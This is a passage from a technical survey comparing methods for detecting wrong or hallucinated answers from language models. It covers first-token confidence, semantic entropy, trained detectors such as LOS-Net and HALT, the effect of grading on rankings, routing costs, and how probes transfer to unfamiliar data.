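Unlike probes, first-token confidence doesn't require access to hidden states or labelled training data. Gabriel and Wang compute it as $1 - H/\log 100$, where $H$ is the entropy over the 100 most likely tokens at the start of the answer. If two tokens are equally likely and the rest have no probability, $H$ is 0.69 and $\log 100$ is 4.61, so the confidence is 0.85. That is high for an even split between two tokens, so the score should not be read as the probability that the answer is right.

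The main comparison in the study was with semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the greedy answer. Gabriel and Wang also asked the models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. They tested three models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects.

| Questions | Model | Stated confidence | Semantic agreement | First-token confidence |
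|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.632 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.614 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.772 |
| Average | | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.820 |

First-token confidence had a higher AUROC than semantic agreement in all six cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only three: Mistral and Qwen on PopQA, and Qwen on TriviaQA. Gabriel and Wang therefore say only that it matches semantic agreement.

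It makes sense that one reading can do so well on short answers, because a model that samples ten answers draws ten first tokens from a probability distribution it has already computed. Counting those draws gives only a rough estimate of the distribution. Agreement on the first word of the ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.752, and first-token confidence beat it significantly in every case. The later words of the samples do add some information, since combining first-token confidence with semantic agreement raised the AUROC by 0.021 on average and by 0.045 for Mistral on TriviaQA.

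The comparison may be a little unfair to repeated sampling. With ten samples, semantic agreement can take only 11 values, which produces many ties. Gabriel and Wang also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, whereas studies of semantic entropy usually sample at temperature 1, where an uncertain model is more likely to give different answers. They did not test semantic entropy itself, P(True) or the probability of the whole answer. Their result is a good reason to try first-token confidence before sampling repeatedly, but it doesn't show that repeated sampling is pointless.

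### Why later tokens of a wrong answer look confident

Using the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer is not necessarily better than using only the first, because each probability depends on the text before the token. In an example from Seo and colleagues, the request is for an explanation about Obama and the answer is "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". Llama-3-8B gives the tokens of "Harry Potter" probabilities close to zero, because they have nothing to do with Obama. From "Philosopher" onwards, the probabilities are close to 1, because the rest of the title is easy to predict after "Harry Potter and the".

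The later tokens measure how well the model knows the title, and an average over the whole answer mixes this up with how well the answer fits the question. Suppose the first token of a wrong name has a probability of 0.02 and the seven tokens after it have 0.98 each. The length-averaged probability is

$$\left(0.02 \times 0.98^7\right)^{1/8} \approx 0.60,$$

which looks fairly confident. On Mintaka, Seo and colleagues found that the correlation between average confidence and correctness weakened as they included more tokens.

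First-token confidence works best when the prompt makes the model start with the answer. When asked to explain a subject, Llama often begins by repeating the subject's name, which is easy to predict whether or not the model has any information about the subject. Seo and colleagues report that it did this for 84.5% of the requests in one such dataset, but for only 12.1% when told to answer in one word. The one-word instruction raised the AUROC of first-token probabilities from 0.495 (chance level) to 0.629 on this dataset, and from 0.595 to 0.731 on new subjects from ParaRel.

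### Learning to read all the output probabilities

Another approach is to train a small network on all the output probabilities so that it learns which ones matter. This uses more than one position but still takes only one pass of the model.

In *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) trained such a network, LOS-Net, with about a million parameters. For each token of the answer, the network receives the token's probability, its rank among the alternatives, and the 1,000 highest probabilities at that position. The alternatives matter because, when a token has a probability of 0.5, the other half may belong to one other token or be spread over hundreds.

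LOS-Net learns from answers labeled right or wrong. The table shows AUROCs on HotpotQA without its supporting articles, on questions about film roles, and on IMDB, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model and questions | P(True) | Semantic entropy | LOS-Net | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B, film roles | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
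| Mistral 7B, IMDB | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B, film roles | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, IMDB | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Both trained methods beat semantic entropy in every row, and LOS-Net did about as well as the probe even though it had no access to hidden states. P(True) did poorly throughout. LOS-Net and the probe were trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, but semantic entropy and P(True) were not. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied LOS-Net to another dataset or model without further training, it did no better than simple probability scores. The comparison mainly shows how much it helps to train on labelled examples that match the test dataset and model.

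The gain is largest on IMDB, where Mistral's average token probability had an AUROC of only 0.54, but a small network trained on the same token probabilities and their ranks reached 0.91. The network may have learned where in the reply the verdict usually appears, and averaging over all tokens discards that information.

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) is similar but uses only the 20 highest log-probabilities at each position. It treats these as a time series and processes them in both directions with a recurrent network of 5 million parameters. The paper scores detectors by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives right and wrong responses equal weight. HALT scored 0.670, a version of LOS-Net with the same training data and the same 20 values scored 0.613, and the best method that used only summary statistics of the whole answer scored 0.430. LOS-Net outperformed HALT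 when it was trained on the dataset used for testing, with AUROCs of 0.69 against 0.65 on HotpotQA and 0.77 against 0.66 on film roles.

In most of these tests, other models wrote the responses, and Shapiro and colleagues ran the text through Llama 3.1 8B to get the probabilities. HALT therefore measured how improbable the text was under Llama, not a model's confidence in its own answer. A detector trained on Llama's probabilities also worked poorly on Qwen's. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540, compared with about 0.507 for random guessing.

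HALT's results against repeated sampling are mixed on text that Llama generated itself. Its AUROC on SQuAD was 0.90, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy, but its AUROC on CoQA was only 0.65, compared with 0.78. Shapiro and colleagues took the semantic entropy figures from another paper, so this was not a true side-by-side test. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which examines how grading affects such comparisons, reports an AUROC of about 0.70 for semantic entropy on SQuAD with two different models. The setups may have differed, for example in whether the model could see the SQuAD passages.

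### How grading changes the ranking

Every comparison so far depends on labels that mark answers as right or wrong, and the methods that produce these labels make mistakes. One common method is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Take the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and the reference answer "Hartford". One of the reply's nine words matches, so its precision is 1/9, and its recall is 1 because it contains the whole reference. The F1 score is

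$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac19 \times 1}{\tfrac19 + 1} = 0.2.$$

Many studies count an answer as correct only if this score is above 0.3 or 0.5, so they would mark the reply as wrong. A detector that gives long replies low confidence will then look good, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

*The Illusion of Progress* graded the same answers with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives AUROCs averaged over NQ Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Perplexity is a single-pass score based on the average token log-probability.

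| Model | Grading | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Advantage of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ROUGE-L | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 0.725 | 0.760 | 0.035 |
| Mistral 7B | ROUGE-L | 0.737 | 0.782 | 0.045 |
| Mistral 7B | Language model | 0.570 | 0.712 | 0.142 |

The choice of grader made almost no difference to these averages for Llama, but for Mistral it determined whether drawing ten extra samples appeared worthwhile. In the most extreme case, Mistral on NQ Open, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L as the grader and 0.584 with the language model judge.

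The paper also compared both graders with human judgments on 200 of Mistral's answers, and the language model agreed with people far better than ROUGE-L did. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so the size of the gap is probably not typical. In a simpler demonstration of ROUGE-L's weakness, repeating sentences in the answers without changing their content raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L on NQ Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

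Grading errors that are unrelated to the detector do much less damage. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) gives a formula for a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the true AUROC is $A$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, the expected shift is about

$$\varepsilon\,|2A - 1|.$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would appear to have 0.78, and one with 0.60 would appear to have 0.58. The better detector's score drops more, but it is still higher on average.

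Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that the ranking of detectors can change if the grader's errors are related to the detector's scores. They tested eight detection methods with seven graders and found that answer length is an important link between those errors and scores. The probability of a whole answer falls with length, and so does the ROUGE-L F1 score. Both therefore penalize long answers, which makes the probability look like a better detector than it is. Language model judges were the least affected by length and agreed best with human labels on 450 answers.

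Answer length may still help detect errors. When *The Illusion of Progress* put solved examples in the prompt and used the language model judge, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. For Mistral, this was better than perplexity (0.635) and not far below semantic entropy (0.732). Santilli and colleagues, however, found that length-based scores ranked last once a language model graded the answers. The studies used different prompts and models, so the value of length probably depends on whether a model tends to give longer answers to questions it can't answer correctly. Measuring length takes almost no computation, so studies should at least report it.

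The evidence for first-token confidence is fairly good by this standard. Gabriel and Wang used a language model judge and checked for an effect of length. After they accounted for correctness, the correlation between confidence and answer length had an absolute value of at most 0.05 in four of the six cases, and was about −0.18 in the other two, Llama and Mistral on TriviaQA. HALT's score also reflects more than length. It had an AUROC of 0.72 on the paper's benchmark, compared with 0.56 for length alone.

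Language model judges can introduce their own biases. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model judges the answers and helps detect errors, its mistakes in the two roles may be correlated, which would make the detector look better. Gabriel and Wang list a possible bias of this kind in their own study, because their judge was Qwen2.5 14B and one of the three models they tested was a smaller Qwen2.5.

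*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used automatic grading, only 14 compared their grader with human judgements.

Ilia and Aziz also compared seven signals using human grading, across 12 combinations of four models and three sets of 100 questions. P(True), stated confidence, and a measure of how rarely sampled answers contradict the main answer each came first in three combinations, though the contradiction measure also came last in two. The probability of the answer, with or without a correction for length, came first in the remaining three. Semantic entropy never came first. Signals that don't need sampled answers came first in nine of the 12 combinations, although 100 questions per set are far too few for a reliable ranking.

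The signal that was best by human labels had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 with the better automatic graders, but often ranked between fourth and sixth with poor ones. Small changes to a grader can also matter. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, ROUGE-L was a good grader with a threshold of 0.1 but mediocre with 0.3.

### What repeated sampling costs

One use of a confidence score is to decide when a small model should pass a question on to a larger one. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, worked out when semantic entropy saves money in this setting. Suppose the small model generates $k$ answers to every question and passes on a share $r$ of the questions, and an answer from the large model costs $\gamma$ times as much as one from the small model. The average cost is $k + r\gamma$, while always using the large model costs $\gamma$.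 The system is cheaper only if

$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}.$$

With ten samples per question and 30% of questions passed on, semantic entropy saves money only if the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much to run as the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues used one pair of models that differ in size by a factor of about 12. For that pair, semantic entropy would cost more than always using the large model, however well it detected errors. A signal that needs only one answer ($k = 1$) saves money if the large model costs more than 1.43 times as much as the small one.

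They also found that semantic entropy can score well by reflecting information that is available without any samples, much as probes can. On synthetic arithmetic problems, a rule based on the number of digits and operations did as well as semantic entropy, so drawing ten samples brought no benefit. On GSM8K, semantic entropy with ten samples detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871 and easily beat a difficulty measure based on the number of solution steps.

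### What access each method needs

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all of these methods. With a commercial model, the choice depends on what the provider's interface returns. Methods that read hidden states will not work if the interface returns only text and probabilities.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT models returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position when they wrote their paper. Shapiro and colleagues chose the same number for HALT, partly because most interfaces had a similar limit. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing language model outputs, displays token probabilities for both Gemini and GPT-4o. Meyer and colleagues treated the token probabilities of Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash as unavailable. Access can also differ between models from the same provider, so developers need to check the documentation for the specific model they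 plan to use.

Having probabilities for only the top 20 tokens is usually not a serious obstacle. Shapiro and colleagues measured 12 models and found that the top 20 tokens held 95% to 99.7% of the probability. LOS-Net performed almost as well with the top ten tokens as with the top 1,000, with an AUROC of 0.718 instead of 0.729 for Mistral on HotpotQA. First-token confidence would probably also work with 20 tokens, but Gabriel and Wang tested it only with 100. P(True) needs only the probabilities of its two labels, which should normally be among the top 20.

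If an interface returns only text, a developer can still ask the model to state its confidence or use the version of semantic entropy that counts answers. The table lists what each method needs once it is in use. It leaves out the labelled questions that every method needs to set a reliable threshold.

| Method | Output probabilities | Model weights | Labelled answers for training | Extra work per question |
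|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | Yes | No | No | None |
| First-token confidence | Yes | No | No | None |
| P(True), basic version | Yes | No | No | One pass over a second prompt |
| Stated confidence | No | No | No | One short reply |
| P(IK) | No | Yes, for fine-tuning | Yes | One pass of the fine-tuned model |
| Correctness probe | No | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| SEP | No | Yes | No, but sampled answers | Almost none |
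| LOS-Net and HALT | Yes, at every token | No | Yes | One pass of a small network |
| Semantic entropy, counting version | No | No | No | About ten answers, plus comparing their meanings |

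## Transfer tests: detectors on unfamiliar data

A trained detector will eventually be used on questions unlike those in its training data. Held-out questions from the same dataset can't show how well it will work on them, because they usually share any accidental patterns in the training questions. A transfer test trains the detector on one dataset and tests it on another, where the accidental patterns should be different. P(IK) and SEPs kept much of their accuracy in the transfer tests in the papers that introduced them. Results were much worse in later studies, which changed the kind of task more.

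### Recognizing the task instead of the error

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 responses in which human annotators marked every claim that the supplied source does not support. The tasks are answering questions from retrieved passages, summarizing news articles, and describing a business from structured data ("data-to-text"). In one data-to-text example, the data list a restaurant's WiFi as "no", but the model writes that the restaurant has free WiFi.

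Models hallucinate far more often on data-to-text than on the other two tasks. The paper's figures for Llama-2-7B imply that the test set has 150 responses per task, with hallucinations in 123 of the data-to-text responses, 52 of the answers and 51 of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a naive rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 responses with hallucinations (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 without (12.1%). The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule depends only on these two rates:

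$$\frac{1 + 0.544 - 0.121}{2} = 0.712.$$

The rule gives every response within a task the same score, so its AUROC on any single task is 0.5. The 0.712 comes entirely from mixing tasks with different error rates.

The table compares the rule with three published detectors. SAPLMA is a correctness probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023. *ReDeEP* (2024) introduced a detector of the same name, which estimates whether a response draws on the supplied source or on the model's stored knowledge. The paper reported the best results on RAGTruth at the time. The correlation is between a detector's scores and the hallucination labels.

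| Detector | Llama-2-7B: AUROC, correlation | Llama-2-13B: AUROC, correlation | Llama-3-8B: AUROC, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 0.712, 0.449 | 0.809, 0.653 | 0.728, 0.482 |
| SEP | 0.714, 0.336 | 0.809, 0.528 | 0.700, 0.371 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704, 0.319 | 0.803, 0.396 | 0.709, 0.405 |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.732, 0.398 | 0.818, 0.548 | 0.752, 0.449 |
| ReDeEP, by chunk of text | 0.746, 0.420 | 0.824, 0.557 | 0.729, 0.396 |

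For Llama-2-7B, the rule beats SAPLMA on both measures. It beats the SEP on correlation, but the SEP's AUROC is higher by 0.002. For Llama-3-8B, the rule has a higher AUROC than both, though another table in the paper gives it 0.708, which is still above the SEP but level with SAPLMA. AUROC is the fairer measure here because it depends only on how a detector ranks its scores, while correlation also depends on how far apart the scores are.

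These scores don't prove that the published detectors use the same shortcut, because a detector could also reach 0.71 by finding real errors within each task. The results by task make that unlikely for ReDeEP. On Llama-2-7B, its token version scores 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text, all well below its combined score. The paper took its SEP figures from *ReDeEP* and gives no breakdown by task for them, so it's unclear from these numbers how much of the SEPs' 0.714 comes from recognizing the task.

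Data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a structured data format that is easy to spot, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified these prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. A probe trained on all three tasks together would lower its training loss by using this distinction, whether or not it learned anything about errors.

### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and applied them to SQuAD, where the models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Two simple classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest (which combines many decision trees), used the hidden state at the last token. Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-2-7B.

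| Detector | Trained and tested on RAGTruth | Trained and tested on SQuAD | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.485 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | not reported | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.516 |

A score can fall just because errors in the new dataset are harder to predict, which is why the middle column matters. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows this with small models trained on a statistical task where the best achievable score is known. On new data, a probe's $R^2$ (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best achievable value also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Relative to what was possible, the probe did as well as before. Harder-to-predict errors don't explain the logistic regression's low score on SQuAD.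 It beat chance by 0.186 when trained on SQuAD itself but by only 0.014 when trained on RAGTruth, so it kept about 7% of its advantage.

However, the study seems to have miscalculated some of these AUROCs by using yes-or-no predictions instead of the underlying scores. That would explain why the classifier based on sparse autoencoder features has an AUROC of exactly 0.5000 whenever it flags every response, and why the logistic regression's AUROC usually equals its average recall over the two classes. For example, if a probe gives a faithful response 0.7 and a hallucinated one 0.9 on a new dataset, it ranks them correctly. But a threshold of 0.5 flags both, so an AUROC calculated from the flags would be 0.5.

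Thresholds often fail this way. According to *SHAM-Bench* (2026), detectors fine-tuned to mark false passages tend to reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data. One detector, trained on a dataset in which 96% of examples contained hallucinations, flagged far too much on datasets where they were rare. So the simple classifiers may have ranked SQuAD answers better than the table suggests. SAPLMA also did poorly, but its results don't show this pattern consistently.

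Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that every method is close to random on unfamiliar data. This is a fair summary of the averages, but there are exceptions. Within RAGTruth, SAPLMA scored 0.653 on Llama-2-7B's data-to-text responses after training only on summaries. For Llama-3-8B, a random forest trained on data-to-text scored 0.634 on questions, compared with 0.739 when trained on questions. The researchers also say that some combinations of datasets, or a narrower definition of hallucination, might give better results.

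### What this means for semantic entropy probes

These results don't contradict those of Kossen and colleagues, because Dubanowska and colleagues included SEPs only in the comparison within RAGTruth, not in the tests across tasks or datasets.

The two studies also tested different kinds of transfer. Kossen and colleagues moved SEPs between four sets of factual questions, which the models mostly answered from memory in a few words or a sentence. The subject changed, but the task and the meaning of an error stayed the same. In RAGTruth, the model is given the source, and an error is a claim that the source doesn't support, even if the claim is true. Moving from summaries to data-to-text also changes the length and format of the response.

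The results support using an SEP on new trivia or biomedical questions, but they don't show that it will work on summaries. An SEP might transfer better than the detectors in this study, since its training labels don't depend on what annotators count as an error, but that would need testing. RAGTruth is also an awkward test for SEPs because its labels describe one sampled response per model and prompt. If a model usually summarizes an article faithfully but made a mistake in the recorded sample, an SEP could correctly predict low semantic entropy and still be marked as missing an error.

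### An earlier warning: negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that SAPLMA could pass one transfer test and fail another that looks easier. SAPLMA is a small neural network with three hidden layers that takes a language model's hidden state at the end of a statement and predicts whether the statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on statements about five subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth. It did well, which suggested that it had learned a general representation of truth.

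Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30B and got similar results on new subjects. They then negated some of the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. The ranges below cover three layers of the model.

| Training statements | Science facts | Negated science facts | Companies | Negated companies |
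|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other subjects, few negations | 0.81–0.83 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.43–0.56 |
| All subjects, plus negations from the other negated set | – | 0.53–0.60 | – | 0.57–0.63 |

Five of the six accuracies on negated statements in the first row are below 0.5. Dubanowska and colleagues describe the accuracy as random, but accuracy below chance is more informative. A probe that completely ignored the word "not" would get about 18% of the negated science facts right, because it gets about 82% of the originals right. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might instead have learned a property like "true and contains no negation". Such a probe would call every negated statement false and get about half of them right. The actual results lie between these two predictions, so the probe may have partly ignored the negation.

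The second row is arguably worse for SAPLMA. These probes were trained on the original version of every test statement, along with hundreds of negated statements from the other set, and still did only slightly better than guessing.

The broader argument is that many properties coincide with truth in any dataset that people can label reliably, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". A probe that has learned one of these properties instead of truth will pass every test in which the two coincide, and more data of the same kind won't reveal the difference. This is a strong argument against calling such a probe a lie detector. It matters less for detecting errors in a narrow, stable stream of questions, where a property that merely accompanies truth may be good enough.

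Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on statements they supplied, not on text the model generated. Their test therefore doesn't show how often negation causes errors when a probe is applied to a model's own answers, which are seldom negated facts.

### Grounding Probes: reading a second model

The best results on the other side come from probing a second model instead of the one that wrote the response. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) give this second model, the observer, the source, the question and the finished response. The observer generates no text. A linear probe on its hidden states estimates whether the source supports the response. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) had already probed an observer model, so the idea is not quite as new as Rathmayr and colleagues believed.

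The probe checks a text against a source and doesn't measure the confidence of the model that wrote the text. It averages the hidden states over all tokens of the response rather than using a single position. Because it needs a source, it is useless for answers from memory, but it works on closed models, since it needs only their text.

The probe, trained on 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth, reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on the test set across four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Asking the same models whether any part of the response was unsupported gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, although this comparison used a single untuned prompt.

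Recognizing the task can't explain most of the probes' performance. They scored 0.861 to 0.880 on data-to-text, 0.858 to 0.870 on questions and 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries. For the 14-billion-parameter observer, the average over tasks was 0.859, against 0.894 for all responses together, so mixing the tasks added about 0.035. Response length also explains little. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but when Rathmayr and colleagues restricted the comparison to responses of similar length, the probe's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.881.

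They also tested whether the probe depends on which model wrote the response. RAGTruth contains responses from six models, and they retrained the probe leaving out each model's responses in turn. One version of this test also removed the evaluation prompts from the training data, since all six models had answered the same prompts. The average change in AUROC was 0.004 or less, though a loss of about 0.02 is within the uncertainty. This is good evidence that the probe transfers between the models that wrote the responses, although all six date from 2023.

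Transfer to a new dataset was less even. Without further training, the probes had these AUROCs on HaluEval, another collection of true and false responses:

| Task in HaluEval | AUROC, four observers |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.837–0.943 |
| Dialogue | 0.682–0.804 |
| Summarization | 0.643–0.704 |

The weaker result on dialogue may be due to its absence from RAGTruth, but the probes also lost 0.10 to 0.17 on summarization, which RAGTruth includes. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that their training and test data follow the same annotation convention, so one can't tell from the high scores on RAGTruth whether a probe detects if the source supports an answer or has learned the annotators' habits. They take the strong result on HaluEval's questions as evidence against the narrowest version of this concern.

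HaluEval may be too easy to show whether detectors transfer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, report that a baseline using only the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on it. When they replaced the prepared answers with newly generated ones, their own probe fell from 0.96 to 0.62. These figures call for some caution because they come from 500 examples, and another table in the paper lists the same probe at only 0.64 on the prepared answers. A probe trained on RAGTruth can also exploit HaluEval's wording only if similar patterns predict errors in both datasets. Length may be one such pattern, since it predicts errors in RAGTruth's question task with an AUROC of 0.712.

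In a smaller experiment in *Grounding Probes*, with 5,000 training responses, Rathmayr and colleagues compared averaging with the two single-token positions that Kossen and colleagues had used. Averaging gave AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.803. The second-last token of the response gave 0.632 to 0.703. The last token of the prompt gave about 0.52, as expected, because the observer had not yet processed the response at that point. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test the writer's own hidden state, which might do better at both positions.

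They also trained probes on at least 100,000 answers to questions that came without a source, labelled by overlap with a reference answer. On RAGTruth, these probes reached only 0.642 to 0.723. Part of the gap arises because these probes read different layers and used a compressed version of the observer. Still, the test resembles the transfer that matters for SEPs, from factual questions to responses based on a source, and it suggests that some of the signal transfers but much of it doesn't.

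### Training on several datasets

Training on several datasets greatly improved transfer for most of the correctness probes that Cho and colleagues tested. Small GPT-2 models gained almost nothing, but they were also the only models without instruction tuning, so size may not be the reason.

Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of their comparison because its format is so different. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, and its weights pointed in a direction almost unrelated to those of the TruthfulQA probes. Excluding HaluEval is reasonable for studying how models represent correctness, but a developer can't exclude their own data because it looks different from the training sets.

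*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) explains uneven transfer by proposing that a model's hidden states contain some directions that separate true from false statements in many domains and others that work in only one. A probe trained on a single domain would pick up a mixture of the two. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains did well on each.

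That result shows that a shared direction exists, but not that such a probe would work on a new domain, because Ying and colleagues trained it on examples from every domain they tested. The same limitation affects part of *DRIFT* (2026), which recommends training one detector on all available data and using it on varied questions without retraining. Its detector did well on four datasets after training on all four. The better evidence is that when the detector was trained on one dataset at a time and given only the question, most AUROCs on the other three were still between 0.72 and 0.88. The study fixed the layer in advance, so the results couldn't benefit from choosing the best layer for each test set.

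Similarity between the datasets is one likely reason single-dataset training worked there and failed for Cho and colleagues. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found good transfer in both directions between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, both mathematics datasets. The model also matters. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on a Llama model beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label by 18.9 percentage points on familiar data and by 15.2 on other datasets. Probes on Gemma and Qwen models did worse than that baseline, on average, on other datasets. Gemma's probes had done better than Qwen's on familiar data, so a good score on familiar data doesn't predict good transfer.

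### Checks for a transfer claim

Dubanowska and colleagues propose several tests for new detectors, and the results above suggest how to apply them.

Evaluation should start with a naive rule, which takes minutes to test. The rule can predict hallucinations from the type of task, the length of the response or whether the question allows only "yes" or "no". If it scores close to the detector, results for each task separately will show whether the detector adds anything. The rule should also be tested on the new dataset, since a shortcut may work there too.

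Logistic regression, a plain linear probe on the same hidden states, scored 0.795 on Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth responses, higher than both SAPLMA and ReDeEP. A more complicated method that can't beat this baseline adds little, even if it transfers well.

The test data should differ from the development data in the same way that the intended use will. A second set of trivia questions is a weak test of a detector meant for summaries. Preferably, the annotators should be different too. The developer must fix the layer, the threshold and all other settings before looking at the new labels, even for methods that need no training. For example, ReDeEP's AUROC on Dolly for Llama-3-8B was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly, but 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth, another dataset of responses based on a source. Reporting both AUROC from the raw scores and accuracy at the fixed threshold would show whether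 the ranking failed or only the threshold.

Negated statements are the easiest way to test whether a probe detects truth. If a probe gives "The earth orbits the sun" a high score, it should give "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" a low one. For a false statement, the scores should be reversed. Some of the negated statements should also cover content the probe wasn't trained on, because SAPLMA did poorly even on negations of statements it was trained on.

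## Confident errors: controlled experiments and theory

Even a detector that measured a model's uncertainty perfectly would miss wrong answers that the model repeats every time it is sampled. How much this limits detection depends on how common such confident errors are, and on whether the hidden states contain signs of error that don't appear in the answers.

### The argument from identical distributions

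Suppose a model answers "Paris" 97% of the time when asked for the capital of France, and "Sydney" 97% of the time when asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. If the other 3% goes to a single alternative in each case, both questions have a semantic entropy of 0.13 nats. The general argument has three steps:

1. Semantic entropy depends only on how the probability is spread over meanings, not on which meaning gets most of it.
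2. A model can learn a falsehood so thoroughly that its answers are as concentrated as they are for a fact.
3. The two questions then have the same entropy, so any threshold flags both answers or neither.

Step 1 is true by definition, and step 3 follows from the other two. Step 2 is an empirical claim. One example is enough to rule out a perfect entropy detector, but the practical cost depends on the share of errors that are like this. Suppose that a share $c$ of the errors have the same entropies as right answers, and that the detector ranks every other error correctly. Comparing a right answer with a confident error is then a coin toss, so the highest possible AUROC is

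$$(1-c) + \tfrac{c}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{c}{2}.$$

If 30% of errors are confident in this sense, the limit is 0.85. If 80% are, it is 0.60.

The same reasoning applies to agreement among samples, first-token confidence and semantic entropy probes. P(True) could in principle be an exception because it uses a different prompt, so a model might answer "Sydney" and then give "True" a low probability.

The argument might also not apply to a correctness probe, because two hidden states can lead to nearly the same answers but differ in ways that a probe can use. The argument doesn't show whether they differ in this way.

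### Invented people with telling surnames

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, deliberately created confident errors. They generated profiles of 20,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. A parameter, ρ, controlled how strongly surnames predicted attributes. With probability ρ, a person had the attribute assigned to their surname, and otherwise a random one. This imitates real patterns, such as the link between surnames ending in "-kov" and Russian birthplaces.

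They trained models similar to GPT-2 on texts about 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded texts for each. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of those people. In a second version, they continued training SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, on the invented profiles mixed with ordinary web text.

The detectors had to distinguish birthplace answers about people in the training data from those about new people. For the GPT-2-style models, the researchers created the new people by changing the middle names of known ones. They tested perplexity, two entropy scores based on next-token probabilities, a score based on attention (how a model combines information from different tokens), and linear probes on hidden states. Some of these worked well when ρ was 0, but detection got much worse as ρ rose, and most methods did poorly at 0.9. The results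 for SmolLM2 were similar.

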